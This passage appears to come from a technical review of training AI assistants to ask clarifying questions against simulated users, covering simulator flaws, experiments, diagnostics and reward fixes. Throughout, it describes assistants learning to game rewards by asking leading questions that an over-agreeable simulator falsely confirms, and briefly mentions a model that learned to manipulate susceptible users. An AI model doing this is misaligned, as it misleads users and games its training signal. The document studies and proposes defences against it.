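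The results also call for caution because the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was both the simulated user and the judge. A model that interprets a question broadly when answering it may interpret it just as broadly when judging what was asked.

The study with people is the best evidence that the trained assistant had learned something useful. Each of the 76 participants worked on six photos, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. They could see the photo throughout as they wrote a request and answered up to 15 questions, and they could stop whenever they liked. An image model then drew a picture from the assistant's description, and participants could earn a bonus if it closely matched the photo.

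With the trained assistant, people answered 2.8 questions per photo, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and took 440 seconds instead of 534. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. Its conversations still improved the results more. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the description moved 0.035 closer to the reference description, compared with 0.018 for the untrained assistant, and the picture moved 0.016 closer to the photo, compared with 0.009. The advantage was clearest when people had answered three to five questions and was not significant when they had answered none or one.

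A question can be good even if it benefits from a simulator's loose reading of the rules. People also answer broad questions broadly, at least when they are looking at the thing they are describing. "Is there anything else?" and "What should be in the background?" both invite more than one detail, but the second directs the user's attention to something they may have forgotten to mention. Only the trial with people could show whether this strategy would work outside the simulation.

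### Fitting one simulated user

An assistant that has adapted to one simulated user should lose some of its advantage with another. Kong and colleagues trained assistants with GPT-4o-mini as the user, then tested one of them with two other simulated users, GPT-4o-mini with improved prompts and the stronger GPT-4.1 with the original prompts.

| Simulated user in the test | UserGym | ColBench | τ²-Bench |
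|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, original prompts | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.173 |
| GPT-4o-mini, improved prompts | 0.563 | 0.483 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4.1, original prompts | 0.558 | 0.502 | 0.215 |

UserGym is a collection of eight kinds of interactive task, and ColBench has the assistant write code for a user whose specifications are incomplete. No score fell, which is mildly reassuring, but neither alternative user was a hard test. In ColBench, the improved prompt told the user to "provide additional relevant information" if the assistant was making good progress. On τ²-Bench, where the user sometimes has to operate tools, a stronger user makes fewer mistakes and so helps any assistant. Kong and colleagues didn't report how an untrained assistant did with the same users, so the advantage from training could have shrunk even as the scores rose.

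*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* contains a similar comparison. With impatient users, the assistant trained with the impatient user recovered 65.9 per cent of the hidden details, slightly less than the 69.1 per cent recovered by the version trained with the patient user. The opposite would be expected if assistants adapted closely to their training partner. However, the two training users had the same model and prompt and differed only in when they stopped answering, so the comparison does not test the effect of a user who interprets questions differently.

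A reward based on the final state of a database still depends on the simulated user. In *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a program compares the database at each step with the target and rewards the assistant for reducing the number of rows that differ. In the restaurant example, the target has one new row, a booking for four. A booking for two earns no reward, so the assistant gains nothing when the user accepts a wrong guess. But the assistant earns the full reward for a booking for four even if the user volunteered the party size in reply to a question about something else.

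Before reinforcement learning, Zeng and colleagues also trained their assistant to imitate conversations between a simulated user and a teacher model, both versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. They kept only the conversations that ended with the database in the right state. This filter removes conversations in which a false yes led to the wrong state, but it keeps those in which the user revealed too much, and may favour them because extra information makes success more likely. Zheng and colleagues' "illusory" successes show how often a correct result can come from a conversation in which the user broke its instructions. An assistant that imitates such conversations learns what works with an unusually helpful user.

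The fully trained model completed 79.5 per cent of τ²-Bench tasks, compared with 40.7 per cent for the model it started from. These tasks were written by people rather than generated by the training pipeline, so the improvement is evidence that the training transfers to new tasks, though not necessarily to new users.

Suh and colleagues tested directly, with 283 participants, whether training with simulated users carries over to people. An assistant trained with a role-playing language model as the user won 51 per cent of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, while one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on people's messages won 58 per cent. An assistant that had learned nothing useful would win half the time, so the role-playing user seems to have contributed little. Even with 283 independent verdicts, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, so 51 per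 cent is indistinguishable from a tie.

This is the clearest sign that the choice of simulator affects what people get from the trained assistant. But the two simulators could have differed in tone, message length, patience and willingness to disagree. Any of these might explain the result, so it doesn't show what was wrong with the role-playing user.

Role-playing users can still be useful for training. The photo-description assistant also trained with a prompted model, and it helped people. But its task was unusually well suited to simulation, because the intent was a fixed list of visible details and a judge checked the assistant's description against it. Suh and colleagues worked with requests from real chats, where much of what makes an answer good never appears in a summary of the user's intent.

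### Has an assistant learned to lead?

The closest evidence, from the photo study, suggests the opposite. The researchers had a language model summarise how the two assistants' questions to people differed, and one difference it identified was that the trained assistant asked fewer yes/no questions. For instance, the untrained assistant asked whether a statue was "meant to represent a Roman or Greek figure", while the trained one asked what the scene should include. People also hedged less when answering the trained assistant.

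These are summaries rather than counts, and they cover only the form of the questions. The question "What specific details should be included for the buildings" presupposes that the picture has buildings, so it is leading unless the user has already mentioned them.

The reward makes the shift away from yes/no questions unsurprising. A yes confirms one detail, while a good answer to a broad question can supply several, so the assistant can benefit from the simulator's tendency to say too much. It doesn't benefit from any tendency to agree falsely, because the judge checks the description against the real details.

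The reward in Deng and colleagues' experiments also depends on the true goal. In one of their examples, a customer wants to exchange a pair of trainers for grey leather ones in size 10 and pay with a gift card. When the assistant asked the customer to confirm the grey leather pair, the customer said yes, and the question scored −0.05. When it asked how the customer wanted to pay, the question scored 0.65. The assistant was right about the grey leather pair, and the customer had already stated that preference, so the example shows that this reward discourages needless checking, but not what happens when the assistant guesses wrong and the user agrees.

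Rewards based on the assistant's own uncertainty or on changes in its behaviour are more likely to encourage leading questions, because a false yes from the simulated user can raise the reward. Kong and colleagues used such a reward, but they didn't measure leading, and their diagnostic would have counted leading questions as targeted. The experiments that measured the form of the questions used a reward that discourages leading. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that the problem is rare.

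An experiment that isolated the effect would vary the false-acceptance rate and hold everything else fixed. The short program that forces a set share of false acceptances when testing a simulator could do the same during training. The experiment would need several other features:

- **Tasks with a few fixed options.** The program has to know whether each proposal is true. Booking details such as party size and time would work.
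- **Rejections without corrections.** The user should reply with a bare "no" in the main runs, since a correction can make a wrong guess pay by itself, and with corrections in a separate set.
- **A user who is unreliable but not agreeable.** In a comparison run, the user should make the same number of mistakes but spread them evenly between false yeses and false noes. If leading questions spread only with the agreeable user, agreement is the cause. If they spread with both, it isn't.
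- **Two rewards.** One should depend on the assistant's own uncertainty and the other on the hidden intent.
- **A starting model that already asks some leading questions**, since training can't reinforce what the model never tries.
- **Several runs per condition.** A small early difference compounds during training, so a single run could mislead.

In the example with four intents, under a reward for apparent information gain, leading questions became advantageous once the rate reached about 16 per cent, or one third if the algorithm divides by the spread of rewards within a group. Testing rates of 0, 10, 25 and 50 per cent would check both thresholds. Leading questions should spread at 50 per cent but not at 10, and the result at 25 per cent would show how much the algorithm matters. With a reward based on the hidden intent, they shouldn't spread at any of these rates.

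The main result would be the share of each assistant's questions that are leading when it handles new requests. Each assistant should then work with a faithful user, to show whether asking leading questions reduces the share of intents it gets right. With four rates, two rewards and three runs of each combination, the core of the experiment takes 24 training runs. Deng and colleagues' model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so these runs needn't be expensive.

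### Checks on a trained assistant

A developer can check an assistant that is already in training without waiting for that experiment. The simplest way is to save copies of the model at intervals, give each copy the same set of new requests, and sort its questions into the five kinds introduced with the restaurant booking, with a separate category for generic questions such as "Anything else?"

The person or model sorting the questions has to see the conversation so far, because a question like "What time should I book the table for two?" is fair if the user has mentioned two people. With 500 questions per copy, a share of 10 per cent has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. The developer should also look at each topic separately.

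A rising share of confirmation questions isn't proof of a problem. An assistant that gets better at guessing has good reason to check its guesses more often. The developer therefore needs to know how many proposals were true, and how often the user accepted the true ones and the false ones. Here are some invented figures for 200 proposals at each stage:

| Assistant | True proposals accepted | False proposals accepted | All proposals accepted |
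|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 114 of 120 | 12 of 80 | 63% |
| After training, with better guesses | 162 of 170 | 4 of 30 | 83% |
| After training, with exploited agreement | 114 of 120 | 52 of 80 | 83% |

The two trained assistants have the same overall acceptance rate. One makes fewer false proposals, and the user still rejects most of them. The other guesses no better than before, but the user now accepts 65 per cent of its false proposals instead of 15. The simulated user hasn't changed, so the second assistant must have found wordings or topics that make the user more likely to accept false proposals. Testing the simulated user before training would not have revealed this, because the questions would have come from an assistant that hadn't yet learned to exploit it.

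Over-disclosure needs a similar check. The developer can count the hidden details in each answer and note whether the question asked for them, as the audit of 667 answers did, but should include the untrained assistant for comparison. The developer can also run both assistants without letting them ask questions. If the trained assistant's lead over the untrained one is just as large, it has learned to guess what users usually want.

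The next step is to test both the trained and the untrained assistant with an unfamiliar simulated user, built on another developer's model and given a different prompt. Both are needed because the difference between their scores measures the benefit of training. For example, if training raises success from 50 to 70 per cent with the familiar user and from 60 to 65 per cent with the unfamiliar one, the trained assistant's score is only five points lower with the unfamiliar user, but the gain from training is three quarters smaller.

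Two language models can share faults because developers train most of them to be helpful assistants. One of the unfamiliar simulated users should therefore be a simple program that looks up each answer in the hidden intent. Its replies will sound unnatural, and it suits only tasks with a limited set of details, but it won't confirm a table for two when the intent specifies a table for four.

A small trial with people is the only check that doesn't depend on a simulator. Participants can write down what they want beforehand or work from an assigned goal. They then use the trained and untrained assistants in random order, without knowing which is which. The developer compares each result with the written goal and records how often participants accepted a false proposal, how many questions they answered, and how long they took.

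The sample can be small. Forty people with six tasks each, answering 2.8 questions per task as in the photo study, would give about 670 answers. If a fifth of the questions contained a false proposal, people would have roughly 135 chances to accept one. An acceptance rate of 20 per cent would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and somewhat more because each person answers several questions. That margin is too wide to detect a small change, but the sample would reveal one as large as the jump from 15 to 65 per cent in the invented example.

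Some participants will change their minds during the conversation, so a mismatch with the written goal isn't always the assistant's mistake. After each task, the developer can show participants the details the assistant acted on and ask which they wanted at the start, which they came to want, and which they just didn't object to.

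## Making the simulated user keep to its intent

A developer whose simulated user accepts wrong guesses can try several fixes. Adding a few lines to the prompt takes almost no effort. Keeping the hidden intent in a program instead of leaving it to the language model takes some engineering, and training a new simulator takes a large collection of human conversations. The fixes that take more work don't always work better, and some correct one tendency but not another.

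### Adding the missing rules

The standard τ-bench prompt has no rule for wrong guesses, so the obvious first step is to write one. For a task like the restaurant booking, three rules would cover false acceptance, presuppositions and over-disclosure:

- If the assistant suggests or assumes anything that contradicts your instructions, correct it, even if its question was about something else.
- If it suggests something your instructions don't mention, say that you have no preference or don't know.
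- Apart from corrections, answer only what the assistant asked.

The exception in the last rule matters because without it the simulated user may leave a wrong detail in the question uncorrected. The simulated user in *When and What to Ask* (2026) is told to answer only the assistant's immediate question and volunteer nothing. Under that rule alone, "Eight o'clock" is a perfect reply to "What time should I book the table for two?", even if the party size is wrong. The prompt in *AskToAct* (2025) also has the simulator ignore irrelevant details around the question, and a simulator could easily treat a wrong party size as one of them.

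A prompt can also make checking a separate step. In one version of the simulator in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, the simulated user judges whether the assistant's final answer fits the user's intent before responding. A developer could require the same judgement before every reply. But self-checking doesn't reliably stop simulators from confirming unsupported details. When Zheng and colleagues had simulators check each reply before sending it, they confirmed such details almost as often as the standard simulator did.

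Prompts that try to make the simulator more human in general have had mixed results. Based on their own comparison of people and simulators, Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and get frustrated after errors. They tried it on 50 τ-bench tasks and scored the simulator's fidelity out of 100. The score averaged four measures of the simulator's behaviour, one of how it rated the assistant, and one of how closely the assistant's success rates with the simulator matched those with people.

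| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the user's words in its first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Overall fidelity | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator followed the prompt's most specific instructions, becoming less polite and holding back more information at the start. But it now expressed uncertainty twice as often as people, and overall fidelity fell. Zhou and colleagues call this a small initial experiment that doesn't rule out better prompts. A single rule about wrong guesses also requires much less change in behavior than this prompt did. Still, a developer who adds one should check for side effects, such as the simulator objecting to correct guesses.

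Different models also exaggerate the same instruction to different degrees. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied the directions about mood and manner in many τ-bench tasks. When told it was extremely distraught, Llama 3-70b wrote stage directions such as "*sobbing*", while GPT-4o simply said it was upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with these directions and 514 without them. Removing the directions raised the assistant's average success on shop tasks from 61.4 to 68.4 per cent, but made almost no difference on airline tasks. A rule that gets one model to correct wrong guesses could therefore make another quarrelsome, so the developer needs to repeat the test with prepared questions whenever the model changes.

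Zhu and colleagues replaced invented personalities with instructions drawn from real people. GPT-4o read the WildChat conversations of some 7,300 users and wrote up to 15 instructions for each, such as "Use 'hmm' or 'ahh' to indicate thinking", with examples from that user's messages. The examples show the simulator how strongly to apply each instruction. A judge model then compared simulated conversations with the real ones in five respects. The match rate rose from 24.2 to 45.3 per cent, and most of the remaining mismatch was in style. Technical knowledge matched 93 per cent of the time with or without the instructions, while the average across the other four respects rose from about 7 to 33 per cent.

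These profiles describe how people write, but they can also affect whether a simulated user sticks to what it wants. In one airline task, the customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. With a hesitant user's profile, the simulator agreed to cancel at the first attempt ("ahh yes please go ahead and cancel it"). The prompt had given the profile the highest priority, although it also stated that the profile governed only the wording. In contrast, Claude 3 Sonnet tended to reveal information it should have withheld, and a terse profile helped it withhold that information. Developers who use these profiles should test acceptance and disclosure separately for each style. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a way to create more profiles by learning a compact representation of real users' conversations and generating instructions for new users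 from it.

Prompts also don't reliably limit what the simulated user knows. Balog and Bakken (2026) argue in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" Is Not Enough* that a role description doesn't remove the model's knowledge. They instead tied each simulated pupil to a particular text and stage of development, which brought its answers closer to those of real pupils. Huang also tried limiting the simulated user's knowledge with a prompt, which helped only partly. Such limits can stop a simulator from answering questions its user couldn't answer or disputing facts its user wouldn't know. But they don't stop it from agreeing to a wrong party size, since it already knows the table is for four.

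### Releasing the intent in pieces

Over-disclosure is easier to control when the designer divides the intent into pieces and decides in advance what releases each one. VagueBench, the test set in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, does this for vague requests to an AI assistant. Its simulated user has a table listing each hidden detail, the topics that should trigger it, and the reply to give. Five rules govern the table:

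- If a question matches a hidden detail in meaning, reveal that detail.
- If it matches none, give a stock reply, such as "no particular preference" or "you decide for me".
- Never volunteer a detail.
- Reveal each detail once. If the assistant asks again, say "I mentioned that earlier" or repeat the answer.
- If a question matches several details, reveal all of them.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into "shards", and their simulated user reveals at most one per turn. One maths problem became a question about when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, followed by separate shards for how many snowballs he makes an hour (20), how many he wants (60), and how many melt every 15 minutes (two). At each turn, GPT-4o-mini picks the shard that best fits the conversation and puts it into natural words. The conversation ends when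 the assistant answers correctly or the shards run out.

The two designs react differently to the same questions. In VagueBench's sample prompt, the user has typed only "Palo Alto Japanese food" and wants restaurant recommendations. The hidden details are an area near University Avenue, a business dinner, about $120 per person, and a private room.

| The assistant asks | Reply under VagueBench's rules | Reply with one piece per turn |
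|---|---|---|
| Is $120 per person about right? | Around $120 per person. | The budget |
| You'd like to stay under $50, right? | Around $120 per person. | The budget |
| Which area suits you for a $50 dinner? | The area, and perhaps the budget | The area or the budget, but not both |
| Would you like a set menu? | A stock reply | Some other detail |
| Is there anything else I should know? | A stock reply | Any remaining detail |

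Both designs handle the wrong guess about the budget well, because the reply comes from a stored value instead of the assistant's wording. VagueBench has no rule about wrong guesses, but looking up the answer has the same effect. The drawback is that a wrong guess gets the right answer just as a neutral question would, so the assistant isn't penalized for guessing. A developer who wants the simulator to distinguish the two can have it answer a wrong guess with only "no".

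Both can leave the presupposition uncorrected. Under VagueBench's rules, the simulator has to decide whether a question about the area also "matches" the budget it mentions. If it decides not, it doesn't correct the $50. A simulator limited to one piece per turn can't answer the question and correct the budget in the same message.

VagueBench's rules may also let through wrong guesses about details the user has already given. The table lists only hidden details, so it omits "Japanese", which appears in the opening message. If the assistant asks, "You'd like Chinese food, right?", a simulator that follows the rules literally finds no match and may reply "you decide for me". The prompt states the user's full need, so a good model would probably object, but the developer can prevent the problem by putting every detail in the table, marking which ones the user has already revealed, and having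 the simulator correct any value that conflicts. For a guess about a set menu, "no particular preference" is a safer reply than "you decide for me", which an assistant may take as permission.

VagueBench is stricter about broad questions. The one-piece simulator reveals a detail on every turn, whether the assistant asks "Anything else?" or asks nothing. That suits Laban and Hayashi, who wanted to see how models cope when information arrives gradually. The average score across 15 models fell from 90 per cent with the whole instruction at once to 65 per cent with shards. Using this simulator to train an assistant to ask questions would recreate the problem that Deng and colleagues found with τ-bench's gradual disclosure.

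Dividing up the intent takes only somewhat more work than editing a prompt. Laban and Hayashi had a model propose the shards and then checked them by hand, which took one to four hours for each set of 90 to 120 instructions. For VagueBench, language models annotated 4,930 requests, which contained an average of 4.6 details each.

The simulators seem to follow these schemes fairly reliably. In several hundred conversations that Laban and Hayashi inspected, fewer than 5 per cent contained an error by the simulator or by the models that interpreted the assistant's answers, and fewer than 2 per cent contained one that disadvantaged the assistant. Those assistants hadn't trained against the simulator, though, so they had no practice finding its weak points. A VagueBench user is also still unusually helpful, because it gives a clear answer to any relevant question. According to the paper, its gains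 are probably an upper bound, since real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate.

### Keeping the goal outside the model

In these designs, one language model still interprets the question, checks it against the intent and writes the reply, and it can fail at any of these tasks. Older simulators separated them. In the agenda-based approach, which Zheng and colleagues trace to work by Schatzmann and others in 2007, a program stored the user's goal and a list of things still to say. The program and the system it talked to exchanged structured messages instead of free text. If the system proposed "party size: two" and the goal contained "party size: four", the program could detect the conflict by comparing the two values. The conversations were stilted, but the program had no bias toward agreeing.

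Zheng and colleagues brought the agenda back with language models around it. Their simulator, ARGUS, starts by having a model convert the user's written instructions into a profile and a list of tasks. A second model checks the result against the original, with up to five attempts to get it right. The tasks go into a stack, like a pile of cards, and the user deals with the top card first. At each turn, a model updates the stack with one or more of four operations:

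- PUSH puts a new card on top when something has to happen before the current task can continue.
- POP removes the top card once the user has dealt with it.
- MODIFY changes a card without adding or removing any.
- WAIT leaves the stack as it is.

The model then writes the user's message, with the updated stack in view. In one published example, a customer called Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The new keyboard must be clicky and full-size, with an RGB backlight, and the thermostat must work with Google Home. The card also includes the condition that Rossi will accept a keyboard without a backlight if none meets all the requirements.

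Suppose the assistant says, "None of our clicky full-size keyboards has a backlight. Shall I order one without?" The condition now applies, so the simulator uses MODIFY to drop the backlight from the card and changes nothing else. The simulator then writes something like "That's fine, as long as it's clicky. I also need the thermostat for Google Home." If the assistant had first asked for Rossi's postcode, the simulator would have used PUSH to put that request on top, answered it, and used POP to return to the exchange.

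Suppose instead that the assistant guesses wrong and asks, "You'd like the quiet full-size one with the backlight, right?" It hasn't said that suitable keyboards are unavailable, so the condition doesn't apply and the simulator can choose WAIT. The card still requires a clicky keyboard, so the faithful reply is "No, it has to be clicky." But the stack only restates this requirement to the language model that writes the reply, and the model can still generate a reply that agrees.

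That may be why ARGUS reduced unsupported confirmations without eliminating them. Its overall behaviour score improved much more. With the largest model tested, the score on shop tasks rose from 73.1 with the standard simulator to 91.3. On bookings for hotels, restaurants and trains, the score rose only three points with that model and fell slightly with three smaller ones. Zheng and colleagues also gave the standard simulators the same structured goals and rules without the stack. This helped in several settings, though never as much as ARGUS. A developer could therefore start by rewriting the intent as a clear list.

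The stack adds a second step to every turn, which makes large training runs expensive. To cut the cost, Zheng and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do both steps, using GPT-5.1 to judge each step for soundness, faithfulness and adherence to the instructions. The smaller model scored 85.8 on shop tasks, well above the standard simulator built on a model nearly 30 times its size. But ARGUS doesn't check its stack during the conversation, so a mistake in one update can affect every later reply. It also needs a goal that can be broken down into tasks.

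For details with definite values, a developer can let a program make the comparison, as the older simulators did. One language model would translate "What time should I book the table for two?" into two entries, a request for the time and an assumption that the party size is two. The program would look up both, find that the party size is wrong, and return an instruction to give the time and correct the party size. A second language model would then write "Eight, but there are four of us." The simulator could accept the wrong party size only if the first model missed the assumption or the second left out the correction, and the developer can measure both errors. This method handles wrong guesses, presuppositions and over-disclosure, but only when the intent fits into a table, which rules out requests such as help with a difficult letter to a friend.

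### Learning from real users

When the intent doesn't fit into a table, a simulator can learn from what people say. Developers usually train an assistant to predict the assistant's messages in a conversation, but Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b to predict the user's messages. The model sees a summary of what the user wanted and the conversation so far, and learns to predict what the real user wrote next. It learns to open with a partial request, add details later, and end the conversation, because the people in its data did.

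When UserLM played the user, GPT-4o's success on coding and maths tasks fell from 74.6 to 57.4 per cent. This shows that UserLM is harder to work with, but not that it is more realistic. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, UserLM scored 62.0 for overall fidelity, below GPT-5-mini with the standard prompt. Its messages contained an average of 4.8 names, numbers and other identifiers, compared with 2.6 for people, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. UserLM keeps to its request well when the assistant tries to change the subject, but it is less good at following detailed instructions such as a hidden intent.

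Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, used the same kind of training specifically to build a better simulated user for training assistants. They report that prompted simulators blindly accept incorrect outputs and give away answers too early. Their "aligned" simulator learned from human messages, with access to the right answer as well as the conversation. They then froze this simulator, and assistants trained against it did better than those trained with a prompted one.

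They also prove a limit on how misleading a simulator can be. Let δᵢ measure how much the simulator's replies at turn i differ from real users' replies to the same assistant, adding up the differences in probability over all possible replies. For a conversation of H turns with rewards no larger than R per turn, the gap between the assistant's expected total reward in simulation and with people is at most

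R × (Hδ₀ + (H − 1)δ₁ + … + δ_{H−1}).

If δ is the same at every turn, the limit is 15Rδ for a five-turn conversation and 55Rδ for ten turns. Early mistakes count for more because they affect everything that follows. These limits are worst cases, and the actual gap may be far smaller. More importantly, δ depends on the assistant. A simulator can match people closely on the questions in its training data and still fail on leading questions, if the assistants in that data seldom asked them. As training makes the assistant ask leading questions more often, its conversations become less like the ones the simulator learned from.

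To cover that case, a developer needs human replies to wrong guesses. The developer could assign each participant an intent and have the assistant deliberately guess wrong in, say, one question out of five. The replies would give the simulator examples of how people correct a mistake. They would also show how often people accept a wrong guess, which is the rate the simulator should match.

Training a simulator only to seem human is risky. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had a judge model compare each simulated reply with the real user's and rate from 1 to 7 which was more likely to be real. The reward rose with the rating, but only up to 5. They set this cap because, in early runs, the simulator had learned to seem more human than the real users. In a test with 360 people, participants picked the simulated text as the real one 57 per cent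 of the time for chat messages and half the time for Reddit comments.

The imitation is impressive, but the judge rated how plausible a reply was for that user, not whether it was faithful to a hidden intent. "Yes, two please" is a plausible reply even if the intent is a table for four, so the simulator would need a separate penalty for contradicting the intent.

Simulators trained on human data can also end conversations too soon. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) compares several simulators with WildChat users, who averaged 4.3 turns. A trained simulator with no further guidance averaged 3.6, while one prompted with a scenario averaged 8.6. An assistant trained with the first would have too few chances to ask questions, and one trained with the second would learn that people put up with almost any number of them. Conversation length is easy to correct, since telling the prompted simulator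 how long to continue brought its average down to 4.5.

### When the user resists too much

Another response to excessive cooperation is to make simulated users difficult on purpose. Shim and colleagues built users who ask for unavailable services, wander off the subject, lose patience or send incomplete messages. An assistant should be able to handle such people, and *ConvApparel* lists unusual patience among simulators' faults. But none of these behaviours involves rejecting a wrong guess, and an impatient user may be even more likely to say "yes, fine" to end the conversation.

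A simulator can also be so strict that it doesn't answer good questions. The one in *AskToAct* refuses to answer if the assistant asks several things at once, such as "How many people, and what time?", though most people would answer both parts. VagueBench's last rule is meant to avoid this problem. The simulated user in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* is harsher still. It gives a fixed reply that the question is "irrelevant" whenever its background information doesn't contain the answer. An assistant that asked about allergies before booking a restaurant would get this reply if the designer hadn't thought to include them.

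A simulator that is too strict can even encourage leading questions. In the example with four equally likely intents, an open question yields 2 bits if the user answers it, and a leading question yields 0.81 bits if the user is truthful. If the simulator rejects 60 per cent of open questions as too vague, they average 0.8 bits, slightly less than the leading question, even though the user never accepts a wrong guess. If the simulator refuses nearly everything, all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, and the training algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

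Rejecting correct guesses does similar damage. Suppose two intents are equally likely and a resistant simulator accepts only 2 per cent of false proposals, but also only 70 per cent of true ones. Its yes or no carries about 0.43 bits of information about the intent. The earlier simulator, which accepted 95 per cent of true proposals and 15 per cent of false ones, gave 0.54 bits, so its answers were more informative despite its higher false-acceptance rate. Anyone lowering false acceptance therefore also needs to check true acceptance and how often the simulator still answers reasonable open questions.

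### Choosing a simulator for the job

To measure the quality of an assistant's questions, a developer needs a strict simulator that keeps its intent in a table, corrects false presuppositions, and discloses only what a question asks for. It should always treat the same question the same way, so that a difference in score comes from the assistant. Realistic wording matters little here. To compare leading questions with neutral ones, the simulator should answer a wrong guess with "no" and nothing more.

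Training needs more varied users, because an assistant trained only with perfect ones won't be ready for people who forget details, misread questions or agree to something they don't want. One approach is to keep the strict simulator's table but vary how its users behave. For instance, if 70 per cent of simulated users accept 2 per cent of false proposals and the rest accept 40 per cent, the average acceptance rate is 13.4 per cent, which is close to the lower estimates for people in the product-search experiment by Zou and colleagues. Patience, message length and willingness to volunteer information can vary too.

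The assistant shouldn't be able to tell which simulated users are agreeable. If the agreeable users all write politely and the others tersely, the assistant can learn to lead the polite ones, much as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to pick out users it could manipulate. Assigning acceptance rates at random, regardless of writing style, removes that cue. The program should also record every false yes, because leading questions can increase the assistant's reward even when simulated users give false yeses only as often as people do.

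Some preferences also need to develop during the conversation. The simulator in *KnowSim* (2026) updates what its user knows as the assistant explains things, which isn't possible with a fixed profile. A simulated user could acquire preferences in the same way, like the person who realized they wanted a Mexican voice only after having trouble with a Colombian one. But the designer should write down in advance what would change the user's mind, because otherwise it's impossible to tell whether the simulated user has formed a new preference or just given in to the assistant.

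The developer should hold back a separate simulator for the final test, ideally one fitted to different people. Zhou and colleagues recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another, with different users and tasks, to evaluate it. They kept their own 451 participants' conversations out of training for this reason. They also suggest having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to see whether the ranking of assistants stays the same.

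## Changing the reward so that leading questions stop paying

Besides fixing the simulated user, the developer has to change how the reward treats a yes. Leading questions can still earn reward even when the simulated user accepts wrong guesses only as often as people do.

### Discounting the yes

In the example with four equally likely intents, the assistant asks, "You want A, right?", and the user accepts a wrong guess with probability α. Bayes' rule gives the probability of A after a yes:

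P(A | yes) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75α).

If the user is truthful, a yes raises the probability that the candidate is correct to 1. If the user accepts half of false proposals (α = 0.5), the probability after a yes is only 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.40. A reward based on this corrected probability reflects the question's true gain of 0.20 bits instead of the apparent 1.41. More generally, a yes multiplies the odds on the candidate by the user's acceptance rate for true proposals divided by the rate for false ones. If those rates are 95 and 15 per cent, a yes multiplies the odds by about six.

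Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, used a correction of this kind in a version of the game Battleship. One player sees the whole board and answers yes/no questions, while the other asks questions or fires. The calculation allows for a wrong answer with probability ε, so a board that contradicts an answer loses weight but stays in play. A question's expected gain is

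H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε),

where p is the probability that the truthful answer is yes, and H is the entropy of a yes/no outcome. Human players' answers were right 92.5 per cent of the time. Choosing questions by this formula raised the expected gain per question by up to 0.227 bits and eliminated redundant questions, which had made up 18.5 per cent of one model's questions.

Grand and colleagues assume that a false no is as likely as a false yes. With an acquiescent user, only a yes is doubtful, so the formula becomes H(p + (1 − p)α) − (1 − p)H(α). For p = 0.25 and α = 0.5, this again gives 0.20 bits.

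The developer has to estimate α and may get it wrong. Suppose the estimate is 10 per cent and the true rate is 50 per cent. After a yes, the calculated probability of A is 0.77 instead of 0.40. The leading question's calculated gain is 0.69 bits, which is more than three times its true gain but still less than the neutral question's 1 bit. In this example, any estimate above about 8 per cent keeps the leading question below the neutral one, even if the user accepts everything. A rough correction therefore removes most of the incentive, although the assistant will still be too confident when it acts.

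Overestimating α also teaches the assistant to avoid useful questions. If the developer assumes α is 50 per cent but the user is truthful, the reward for the leading question is 0.33 bits when it should be 0.81.

A fixed estimate also goes out of date as training changes the assistant's questions. Suppose the developer measures a rate of 15 per cent, and the assistant then finds wordings that raise it to 65 per cent. The measured gain rises from 0.49 to 0.56 bits, while the true gain falls from 0.49 to 0.13 bits. The assistant therefore still gets a slightly higher reward for finding wordings that get a yes.

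Periodically remeasuring the rate with the assistant's current questions limits this drift. A more direct remedy is to use the intent swap during training. The developer also puts each question to a second copy of the simulated user, whose intent reverses whether the guess in the question is true. If both copies say yes, the question gets no reward. This requires one extra reply per question.

### Scoring the true answer with a frozen model

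CIGAsk, the training method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, uses the right answer to compute rewards, so it doesn't need to estimate α. In its main experiment, the assistant answers questions about financial tables, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. After each clarifying question, a model that training doesn't update computes the log-probability of the right answer twice, once with the user's reply and once with the reply deleted. The difference is the reward for the question, and it is negative when the reply points to the wrong year.

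When the assistant being trained did the scoring instead of a frozen model, its F1 score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and it asked for clarification on 23 per cent of ambiguous questions instead of 87 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run.

However, CIGAsk limits each score to between −0.5 and +2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the lower limit reduces the penalty for a false yes. Suppose, as before, that after a yes the scoring model gives A a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. A false yes then scores −0.5 nats instead of −3.2. At α = 0.5, the limit raises the leading question's average score from −0.76 to +0.26 nats, and the average stays positive until α reaches about 0.94. The neutral question still scores higher, at 0.69 nats, but a developer worried about false acceptance should allow scores below −0.5.

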